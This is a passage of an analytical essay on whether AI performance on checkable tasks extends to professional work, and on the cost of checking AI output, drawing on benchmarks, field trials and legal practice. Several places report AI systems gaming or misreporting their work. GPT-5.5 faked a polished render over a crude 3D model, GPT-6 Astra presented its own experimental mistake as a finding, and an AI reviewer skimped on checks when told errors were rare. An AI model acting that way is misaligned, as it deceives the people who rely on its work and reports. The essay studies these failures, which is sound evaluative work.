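The models' lead over the managers is convincing. The gap between Gemini and the best investor is less certain (*p* = 0.063), and the best of 19 models will usually have had some luck. But GPT-5 and most of its variants also scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so luck alone doesn't explain Gemini's result. Claude models did poorly despite their strong results on common benchmarks, which suggests that general ability doesn't translate reliably into this kind of foresight. The investors were students or recent graduates rather than leading venture capitalists, and money raised on Kickstarter is only a proxy for success, since a popular project can still fail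 to deliver its product or make a profit.

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify startup founders who went on to succeed. Only 1.9 percent of founders in its market index succeeded. Among founders picked by leading investment firms, about 5.5 percent succeeded, 2.9 times the index rate. Among those picked by the model DeepSeek-V3, over 11 percent did, more than six times the index rate. But a forecaster can raise this percentage by picking only a few obvious candidates, and an investor needs to find enough companies to fund. A model may also recognise a founder from its training data, which wasn't possible with the live Kickstarter projects.

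Predicting which plans will succeed is only part of strategy. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested whether AI advice improved real businesses in a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They randomly gave half the entrepreneurs a GPT-4-based business adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide, then compared the two groups' revenues and profits.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial in which an AI adviser had no detectable average effect on entrepreneurs' performance. The adviser made entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial do nearly 10 percent worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15 percent. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The researchers say the results depended on whether an owner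 could tell good advice from bad (*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

Random assignment solved the attribution problem, but the trial could still easily have missed a modest benefit. For a measure such as profit, the sample-size formula becomes 16 × variance / *d*². With 320 businesses in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only average effects of at least √(16/320), or about 0.22, standard deviations. Measuring each business several times lowers this threshold somewhat. Differences between subgroups are harder to measure than an average effect, so the contrast between strong and weak entrepreneurs needs confirmation in another trial.

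The Kenyan results also show why profits would be a poor measure of advice when training an AI adviser. The same suggestion could receive a high reward if the owner used it well and a low one if the owner ignored the useful part. A developer would need to know what each owner did with the advice and whether it suited the business.

*Mapping AI into Production* (2026) describes a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. The researchers told some of the firms how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, and these firms found 44 percent more uses for it than the others. The experiment tested information about where to use AI rather than strategic advice from AI. The number of uses is also only a proxy for financial benefit, since a firm can find many uses that don't pay for themselves.

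### Human strategists learn from the same results

Human strategists get poor feedback too, so poor feedback is a weak argument that AI can't match them. A chief executive may make only a few acquisitions in her career, and she never sees what would have happened without them. Csaszar and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which seasoned experts often predicted no better than chance. They also cite a study by Peterson and Wu in which entrepreneurs with more experience launching products were worse at predicting how long a launch would take.

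AI may learn more from poor feedback than a person can. A developer can train one model on thousands of resolved forecasts from many industries, while an executive learns mostly from her own company. But she may know why a customer left or which manager is likely to resign, and much of this is never written down. Some strategy scholars, including Felin and Zenger, also argue that the best strategies come from new theories about a business rather than from patterns in past data. The Kickstarter study doesn't test this, because its models only ranked other people's ideas.

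A board would still struggle to find out whether an AI adviser was better than its chief executive. But it could ask both for probabilities on many smaller events that affect the decision, such as whether a competitor will cut prices by June or whether that competitor's main customer will renew its contract. Within a year or two, it might have enough outcomes to see whose forecasts were more accurate. That would help it decide whose predictions to rely on, but it wouldn't show who was better at deciding how to act on them.

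## Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to professional work

If skill carries over from checkable tasks as well as Amodei suggests, a board could get good strategic advice from a model that was never trained on strategy, and the lack of graders for such work would matter much less. The published evidence shows that some skill carries over, but that models do much worse when people hold their work to the standards they would apply to a colleague's.

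### Training on one subject and testing on another

The most direct test is to train a model only on checkable tasks and then measure its other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most that did well at mathematics showed little improvement in other areas.

They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using two methods. A copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved outside mathematics, while a copy trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general ability. Imitation changed the model's internal workings and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model already sometimes gives, so it may disturb less of what the model knew.

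Carry-over also seems to depend on how much material from an area was in a model's original training text. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 92,000 checkable problems from six areas. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other areas. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables required training on problems of the same kind. The researchers suggest that this is because these areas appear much less in the original training text. By that reasoning, training on mathematics might improve a model's analysis of published court decisions more than its ability to negotiate settlements, which lawyers mostly do in private.

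Most of the tests in these two studies have fixed answers, so they provide little evidence about open-ended work. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) report that training with automatic checks carries over only weakly to requests such as outlining an essay or planning meals. They then trained small Llama and Qwen models to reason at length before answering ordinary requests, with another model scoring the answers. These models scored three to seven points higher on three chat benchmarks than models trained without the reasoning step. Reasoning helped with open-ended work, but the models learned to apply it there with the help of a grader for that work.

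Skill doesn't carry over perfectly even between two checkable subjects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 164 on the matching index for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

The controlled experiments used small models and a narrow range of training problems. Leading developers train much larger models on many more kinds of task and publish few details. Tests of current models on professional work are therefore better evidence of what those models can do, although they can't show which part of the training produced those abilities.

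### Three benchmarks of professional work

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three benchmarks that use realistic office or freelance tasks. Top scores in February 2026 ranged from 4 to 74 percent.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
| Work | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Freelance projects such as animation, product design and architecture | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
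| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grader | Experts choose between the AI's work and a professional's, or call a tie | People judge, as a reasonable client would, whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's | An AI judge checks the answer against a rubric of facts |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

Task length doesn't explain these differences. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but its top score was less than half of GDPval's. One reason may be that its developers revised the tasks to make them harder for AI. They also placed the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects, whereas a GDPval task comes with only the files it needs. The standard of success also differs. An AI system can win a GDPval comparison with flawed work if the professional's version is worse, but an answer to an APEX-Agents task has to contain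 the right facts.

The Remote Labor Index was hard for other reasons. It uses projects whose results an evaluator can see or hear, so it favours multimedia work, at which AI was weak. The early tests also gave models only an hour per project and little of the software that freelancers use.

None of the three benchmarks has many tasks like deciding whether to settle a lawsuit, where the right answer is hard to put in a rubric. One legal task in APEX-Agents is to determine whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. This takes expertise, but the answer can be written in a rubric. On all three benchmarks, the AI system also gets one set of instructions and can't ask the client what she wants.

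OpenAI's GDPval paper reports that human experts agreed with one another on 71 percent of comparisons, and that an automated grader agreed with the experts on 66 percent. OpenAI advises against replacing the experts with the grader even though the gap is only five points, and later work on the Remote Labor Index has shown why.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opened the AI and human versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The judge was adjusted to match human verdicts on four older systems, whose combined success rate was 3.3 percent. On two newer models, it passed more projects than human evaluators did: 17.9 percent versus 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, and 18.8 percent versus 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

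The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer choose between them. But it made progress look two to three times greater than it was. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of the room. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it. Current AI systems are still poor at using such software, so an AI judge tends to share the weaknesses of the system it grades.

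Human evaluators have also recorded rapid progress on the Remote Labor Index. The best score was 2.5 percent when the benchmark came out in late 2025, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) relays figures that Anthropic published in November: 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

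Some of this increase comes from better test conditions. By July, models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI system that criticised each draft until it approved it or the budget was spent. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. But Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more software when it scored only 4 percent, so better conditions are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

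GDPval scores had less room to grow. OpenAI reported a score of about 85 percent for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and left GDPval out of its table of professional benchmarks for the later GPT-6 Astra. The 30 percent score on APEX-Agents is also too old to describe current models.

### Meeting an employer's standard

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid benchmarks' bias towards tasks that are easy to check. A researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, asked AI systems to do three pieces of his own work, and they failed at all three: rebuilding an interactive economic model, writing an article from survey data, and copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites.

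The failure to copy the article is the most revealing, because anyone can check the result in a few minutes by comparing the two versions. One system struggled to copy and paste, and another invented the footnotes. Models were bad at operating websites through a screen, and difficulty in grading can't have been the main reason. Some of their failures at professional work probably have equally ordinary causes, which could be harder to notice when the work is harder to grade.

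Epoch later turned this into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected all the work or sent it back for revision, and the authors stress that the score doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automating the job.

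Meeting most of the criteria on a list is much easier than meeting all of them. Suppose a task has 20 criteria, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

In practice a model that meets one criterion is more likely to meet the others, so complete successes should be more common than this, but they are still rare. AA-Briefcase tests models on tasks built from the emails, transcripts and data of projects that last several weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, met every criterion on only 3 percent of the tasks.

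The leading models Epoch tested did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of identifying its own mistake. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow when it was asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, but it included too much information.

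Both mistakes were failures to judge what matters, which is also the hard part of writing a settlement memo. But such mistakes aren't necessarily hard to grade. A researcher who noticed the empty answers could explain the error in a sentence, and a designer could see that the graphic was cluttered. The models may lack practice at this work because developers haven't built training tasks for it, rather than because no one can tell good work from bad.

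In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round with six models, including the two with the best scores on Epoch's index of general ability. None met the employee standard. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, but the test matters because the models fell short even with the context that other benchmarks leave out.

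The Automation Reports can also hide progress. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now automates part of that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average score will understate how much of Epoch's work models have taken over.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

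Mathematics and graphic design differ in subject as well as in how work is graded, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of grading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem by applying two standards to the same pieces of code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software repairs described earlier. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by AI systems from mid-2024 to late 2025 and said whether they would accept each one and, if not, why.

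Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent of these, so METR divided each AI system's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34 percent of a system's changes, its adjusted score would be 50 percent.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. The systems scored about 24 percentage points lower on maintainer review than on the tests. Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem properly or broke other code, and better tests could have caught these failures. Others worked but were poorly written, which matters to maintainers because they have to read and modify the code for years.

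An earlier METR study found a larger difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 percent of 18 tasks from open-source projects, but METR judged that none of the changes that passed was ready to use. Fixing one would have taken about 26 minutes on average, compared with about 80 minutes for a person to do the whole task, so these changes could still save time.

These results are strong evidence that models do worse under a stricter human standard even when the field, the tasks and the systems stay the same. They don't show that the systems couldn't learn to meet that standard. A human programmer who submits a change gets comments and revises it, but the AI systems had only one attempt. The systems also lacked full information about the maintainers' preferences, many of which a project could write down. The systems METR tested are now at least a year old, and AI systems have improved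 considerably at coding since then.

### Results from thousands of work tasks

Mertens and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They turned the US government's descriptions of occupations into more than 3,000 tasks that a language model could do in text, and workers in those occupations evaluated the results. According to AI CERTS's *MIT AI Study Signals Predictable Workplace Automation*, the evaluators graded each result as a manager would, and a result passed as "minimally sufficient" if it needed no edits.

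Across more than 17,000 evaluations, the pass rate rose from about 50 percent for models from mid-2024 to about 65 percent for models from just over a year later. The researchers call this a rising tide, meaning that ability grew gradually across many tasks at once rather than surging in a few. Legal work was among the weakest fields, with about half of the results passing.

Models improved broadly on these tasks, even though most have no answer key. This is evidence against the idea that automation stalls wherever no automatic check exists. The weak legal results fit the idea that hard grading causes delay, but legal tasks may also depend more on local rules and on facts about the client, and lawyers may grade more strictly than people in other occupations.

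"Minimally sufficient" is also a low standard. A thorough settlement memo could meet it and still recommend the wrong course. The study therefore shows that models increasingly produce work that people in the field would accept, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of the judgment in that work.

### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They make the claim while discussing how to measure whether AI can automate AI research. Their evidence is the rapid progress on verifiable tests and the trial by Kirgis and colleagues described earlier, in which expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers. The trial is evidence of a gap, but a single round can't show that the gap is growing.

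METR's study offers some direct support for the claim. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the systems' scores from the maintainers rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their scores on the automatic tests. METR considers this estimate less certain than the gap between the two sets of scores, because it depends on only a few systems.

More recent results point in both directions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores for that model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tests:

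| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | +14.6 |
| SRE-Bench (working out how software works without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% | +32.1 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | +1.4 |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine, graded by an AI judge) | 60.5% | 63.4% | +2.9 |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | +2.6 |

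Progress varies so much among checkable tasks that a few pairs of benchmarks can support almost any conclusion. The mathematics, medicine and design results alone would suggest that the gap was widening quickly, but the score for software engineering, which is also checkable, rose even less than the medical one.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that the gap between performance on checkable tasks and on professional work has recently narrowed, at least in percentage points. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 15.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a difference of 72 points. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, so its difference would be less than 59 points even with a perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4.

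However, a score near 100 percent has little room to rise, so any benchmark that starts lower will eventually seem to catch up. Counting successes per failure avoids this ceiling. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, successes per failure on the Remote Labor Index rose by a factor of about 3.7, from 0.19 to 0.70. The same factor in mathematics would take a model from 87.8 to about 96 percent. GPT-6 Astra has scored higher than that, so if Fable 5.2 is as good at mathematics as GPT-6 Astra, the gap between mathematics and the Remote Labor Index has grown by this measure, even though it has shrunk in percentage points.

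Strict standards make trends even harder to interpret. In the example with 20 criteria, raising the chance of meeting each one from 85 to 95 percent raises the chance of a fully acceptable result from 4 to 36 percent. The rise on the Remote Labor Index between February and November was similar. A test that counts only complete success can show almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump, even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Such a test is therefore poor evidence that low scores reflect a lasting limit or that a sudden jump reflects a breakthrough in judgment.

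Task length seems to matter less than one might expect. Models' success rates on the Remote Labor Index weren't lower for tasks that take people longer, and Mertens and colleagues found only a gradual decline as text tasks got longer. In July, models still couldn't do quick jobs such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would have taken a person hours.

Missing context is harder to rule out. A long-serving employee knows what her manager disliked about the last report, but even Epoch's test gave models only what a new hire would know. If missing context is the main obstacle, better access to a company's records would help more than better graders. Developers could test this by giving a model a year of a manager's comments before it starts work.

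Repeating METR's experiment with each new generation of models, and running similar experiments in other fields, would provide the best evidence on whether the gap is growing. A law firm could have models draft settlement memos from its closed files. One grader would check the deadlines, citations and damages calculations, while a panel of partners decided whether they would send the memo to the client. If newer models stopped making errors in the checkable parts but the partners kept rejecting the memos, that would be much better evidence of a growing gap than comparisons between mathematics and animation.

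## What it costs to check AI work in use

A law firm partner who receives an AI-written settlement memo can't tell at a glance whether it's good. She has to check it, and checking may take more time than the AI saved.

### A model of delegation

Using an AI draft pays when:

checking time + (chance of rejection × time to redo the work) + expected loss from missed errors < time to do the work unaided + expected loss from human errors

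Suppose a memo takes a lawyer four hours to write, and she rejects 35 percent of AI drafts and rewrites them from scratch. That is about the failure rate in the study by Mertens and colleagues. This example ignores missed errors for now. If checking takes 1.5 hours, the average memo takes 1.5 + 0.35 × 4 = 2.9 hours, which saves her 1.1 hours. If checking takes three hours, the average memo takes 4.4 hours, and she would do better without AI. She breaks even at 2.6 hours of checking.

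Improving the model doesn't eliminate the time spent checking its work. If every memo the AI wrote were acceptable to her, but she still spent three hours checking each one, she would save only one hour per memo.

Suppose a serious error takes 100 hours to fix once it reaches the client. This table uses invented error rates to show how a rare mistake can change the result.

| How the lawyer works | Working hours | Memos with a serious error | Expected loss, in hours | Total hours |
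|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.0 | 1% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| AI draft, 1.5-hour check | 2.9 | 3% | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| AI draft, 3-hour check | 4.4 | 1% | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Flawless AI draft, 3-hour check | 3.0 | 0% | 0 | 3.0 |

The quick check saves 1.1 hours of work but adds two hours of expected loss. A lawyer who timed herself would see only the saving, because the errors are discovered later and someone else often bears the loss.

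Few people know how much time they will lose to a missed error. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests calculating how large that loss must be before the AI stops being worth using, by dividing the time saved by the increase in the error rate. Here, 1.1 hours divided by 0.02 gives 55 hours. He applies this to the Boston Consulting Group experiment described earlier. On the problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who had the model and some instruction in using it finished 11.5 minutes sooner but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The AI was therefore worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

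*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced OpenAI's test of professional tasks, uses a similar formula but doesn't account for errors the reviewer misses. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to do a task, so it was 90 times as fast as an expert, but graders preferred its work to the expert's only 39 percent of the time. If an expert reviews every draft and redoes the other 61 percent, the average task takes 360 minutes, so the expert is only 1.12 times as fast as when working alone. With the older GPT-4o, the expert would have been slower than without AI.

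This estimate is probably too pessimistic about GPT-5. A draft can be worse than an experienced professional's and still be good enough, and a reviewer can often repair a draft instead of starting again. Lijo calculates that if repairs took no time, work with GPT-5 would be about 3.6 times as fast. That is the upper limit as long as experts spend 109 minutes reviewing each draft. However, neither figure accounts for errors that the reviewer misses. When other experts examined the drafts that had lost to a human's, they rated about 3 percent as catastrophic if used in real life.

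Newer models are closer to this limit. If experts accepted 85 percent of drafts, which is about GPT-5.5's score on the benchmark, and the other times stayed the same, the work would go 2.3 times as fast. Review would then take 109 of the 174 minutes needed, so faster checking would help more than a better model.

### The verification-value paradox

Some lawyers doubt that AI saves them time. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more lawyers need to check its outputs manually, so its net value to them is often negligible. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he says that lawyers must "exhaustively verify" anything an AI produces because they have to stand by its accuracy. He cites a study in which AI tools made for law firms produced false information 17 to 33 percent of the time.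 Courts have already reprimanded lawyers for citing invented cases in their filings.

In the four-hour example, Yuvaraj is right whenever checking takes more than 2.6 hours. He offers the paradox as a hypothesis and doesn't measure how long checking takes. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, objects that lawyers already check the work of junior colleagues, who also make mistakes. A lawyer replied in the comments that looking for a case that doesn't exist can take a long time, and that a checker also has to look for what the AI left out. The point about omissions is stronger, because a script can check in seconds whether a citation is in the database, but finding a precedent the memo should have mentioned may mean repeating the research.

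The critique doesn't measure checking time either, and practitioners' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. Lijo describes a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, and misjudged the effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. A follow-up in late 2025 included only nine programmers from the first experiment, who were about 18 percent faster with AI.

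Yuvaraj's weakest assumption is that every output needs a full manual check. Lijo's model of checking gives a way to test it. The longer a reviewer looks for an error, the more likely she is to find it, but each extra minute helps less than the last. The checking time that minimises her total expected cost is:

checking time = *k* × ln(*q* / *q*₀), where *q*₀ = *k* / (*c* − *r*)

Here *q* is the share of drafts that contain an error, *k* is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one, *r* is the time it takes to repair it and *c* is the time lost if it is missed. Checking isn't worth the time if *q* is below the threshold *q*₀. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes and missing it wastes 600 minutes, so *q*₀ is about 0.85 percent. A reviewer should then spend about 18 minutes on each draft if 30 percent contain errors,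 6 minutes if 3 percent do, and no time if 0.3 percent do.

So lawyers should check less as models improve, contrary to the paradox, but the time saved grows slowly. Cutting the error rate from 30 to 3 percent saves less than 12 minutes of checking per draft. The finished work doesn't improve until the reviewer stops checking altogether, because until then she uses the better model to save time. She lets an error through in about 0.85 percent of drafts at either error rate.

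Higher stakes, by contrast, justify longer checks. If missing an error cost ten times as much, the reviewer should spend nearly 12 minutes more on each draft. The paradox could therefore hold if lawyers responded to better models by giving them higher-stakes work. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly describes checking costs as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

### Cheaper ways to check

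Checking everything by hand may not be the most accurate method. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI system from Google DeepMind checked 1,918 sentences written by the model Gemini.

| Who checked the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people checking the 280 sentences on which it was least confident | 89.3% |
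| The same, with people also seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People judged 71.3 percent of those 280 sentences correctly, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. The best method used human checkers on only 15 percent of the sentences and was more accurate than having people check them all. This is good evidence against requiring people to check everything. But the checkers were online workers rather than professionals, and they were checking facts that a person could look up. Nearly 9 percent of the final verdicts were also still wrong, which would be far too many in a court filing.

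**Links to sources** save time because the reader doesn't have to search for the relevant passage. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about news articles, 30 percent of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI's explanation of the answer. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published averages.

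| What people saw | Time per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 60% | 2% |

The paragraphs cut checking time by more than a quarter without leading people to accept more wrong answers, although people also rejected more right ones. People checked fastest with the explanations but accepted most of the wrong answers. The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might have done less harm. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the result.

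**Splitting the work** lets a checker quickly verify the easy parts, such as the citations and deadlines in a settlement memo. The Google DeepMind system broke each sentence into claims and looked for evidence on each. Splitting works less well for problems that affect the whole memo, such as a missing argument. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people judging lists and summaries were more accurate with the full article than with an AI explanation.

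**AI critics** look for mistakes and show them to a human grader. Jain and colleagues write that one such system, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. An AI reviewer can also check less thoroughly when it is told that errors are rare. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, 30 percent of which contained a wrong figure. It could look up nine lines in the companies' accounts. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it left no wrong figures in the briefs. When they put the rate at 3 percent, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5 percent of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. It corrected the mistake every time it looked up a line that exposed one. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference.

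**A track record** can justify skipping some checks. By a standard statistical rule that Lijo uses, showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* checked drafts in a row without an error. In the example of the four-hour memo, a serious error loses the firm 100 hours. Even if a 1.5-hour check caught every such error, it would be worth doing only if more than 1.5 percent of drafts contained one. To show that the rate was lower, the firm would need about 200 error-free drafts in a row, which would take 300 hours to check.

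A firm that handles 200 disputes a year would need a year to build that record, and by then it would probably be using a different model. A call centre could do it in a day. After that, **auditing a sample** of one memo in ten would take an average of nine minutes per memo. An audit can show that quality has slipped, but it doesn't catch errors in the other nine memos. It also catches only errors that the auditor can recognise, so it works better for wrong deadlines than for bad advice.

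### When people accept wrong answers

These methods depend on people noticing when the AI is wrong, but people often rely on the AI too much. In the Google DeepMind experiment, showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right but significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only its search results and quotations improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably reduce it when the AI was wrong. After people had more practice, the quotations stopped helping, and showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence score made them less accurate overall.

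*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but brought no significant gain when it was wrong, which is when people most needed help. The AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions.

Even experts can be misled by AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched from a right judgment to a wrong one 38 times and from a wrong judgment to a right one 29 times. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. A more accurate AI would change the balance of harm and benefit, but it might also make people even less inclined to question it.

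In Lijo's model, trusting an AI too much loses more time than trusting it too little. Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average and many drafts contain one. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes.

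### The Deloitte reports

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report on a welfare compliance system to the Australian government. According to Paoli (2025) in Fortune, the report cost about US$290,000, cited academic papers that don't exist, and included a quote that wasn't in the court judgment it was attributed to. Chris Rudge, a welfare researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors because the report attributed invented work to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. The Australian Financial Review published the story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

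The false references looked convincing. One gave exact page numbers in a book about the welfare agency Centrelink, according to emails released by the employment department, DEWR. Yet it was among the easiest parts of the report to check, since anyone can search a library catalogue for a book. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", and it refunded part of the fee. According to Fortune, a second Deloitte report, for a government client in Canada, also contained fabrications.

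The difficulty of evaluating expert work can't explain these failures, because checking the references would have taken hours at most. The firm's reviewers skipped that check, and an academic outside the firm did it instead. The case also raises doubt about the rest of the report, because unsound recommendations would not have given anyone such an obvious reason to complain.

### Checking as the scarce input

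Economists have begun to treat checking as the main limit on what AI can contribute. In the theory of Catalini and colleagues, the cost of verifying a task is:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time / expert's experience

Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to appear, which is milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. The expert doesn't work throughout those years, but she is responsible for any error that hasn't appeared yet. Experience lowers the cost of a check because an experienced lawyer can foresee problems without waiting for them, but experienced people also charge more. If twice the experience would halve the cost of a lawyer's check at the same rate, but she charges three times as much as her junior colleague, her check costs 1.5 times as much as his.

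The theory's main assumption is that human time and experience limit how much AI work can be checked. Catalini and his co-authors reject using one AI system to check another as a solution, because the two may share blind spots, which would create false confidence.

One objection is that verification remains expensive partly because of how the theory defines it. When a firm turns a check into an automatic test, the theory counts that test as part of doing the task, so any check that becomes cheap is no longer verification. Automation depends on how quickly firms can turn expensive checks into cheap ones, and the theory doesn't settle that.

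The Google DeepMind results also suggest that the same amount of human time can cover more work, since people needed to look at only 15 percent of the sentences. But the results also give some support to the worry about blind spots. By the published figures, the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone, and no person would have seen those mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

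Time-consuming checking may also make automation sudden rather than slow. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Small changes in her ability or the AI's can make her switch abruptly between these choices. In the four-hour example with three hours of checking, again ignoring missed errors, AI saves time only if the lawyer rejects fewer than 25 percent of drafts. If a better model lowered her rejection rate from 35 to 26 percent, nothing would change at her firm, but a further drop to 24 percent could lead her to use AI for every memo.

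## Evidence from law

Legal work ranges from citations, which anyone can look up, to advice that can't be proven right. If the difficulty of evaluation were the main obstacle for AI, it should do well on citations and badly on advice. The evidence only partly fits this pattern.

| Legal work | What a checker can do | What stays in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Citations and quotations | Look up each one in about a minute | Whether the case supports the point, and whether the lawyer missed a better one |
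| Document review | Read a random sample | Whether a crucial document is among those nobody read |
| Contract drafting | Compare the draft with a list of required terms | Whether the terms suit the deal |
| Advice and advocacy | Ask other lawyers for their opinion | Whether another course would have served the client better |

### Citations and quotations

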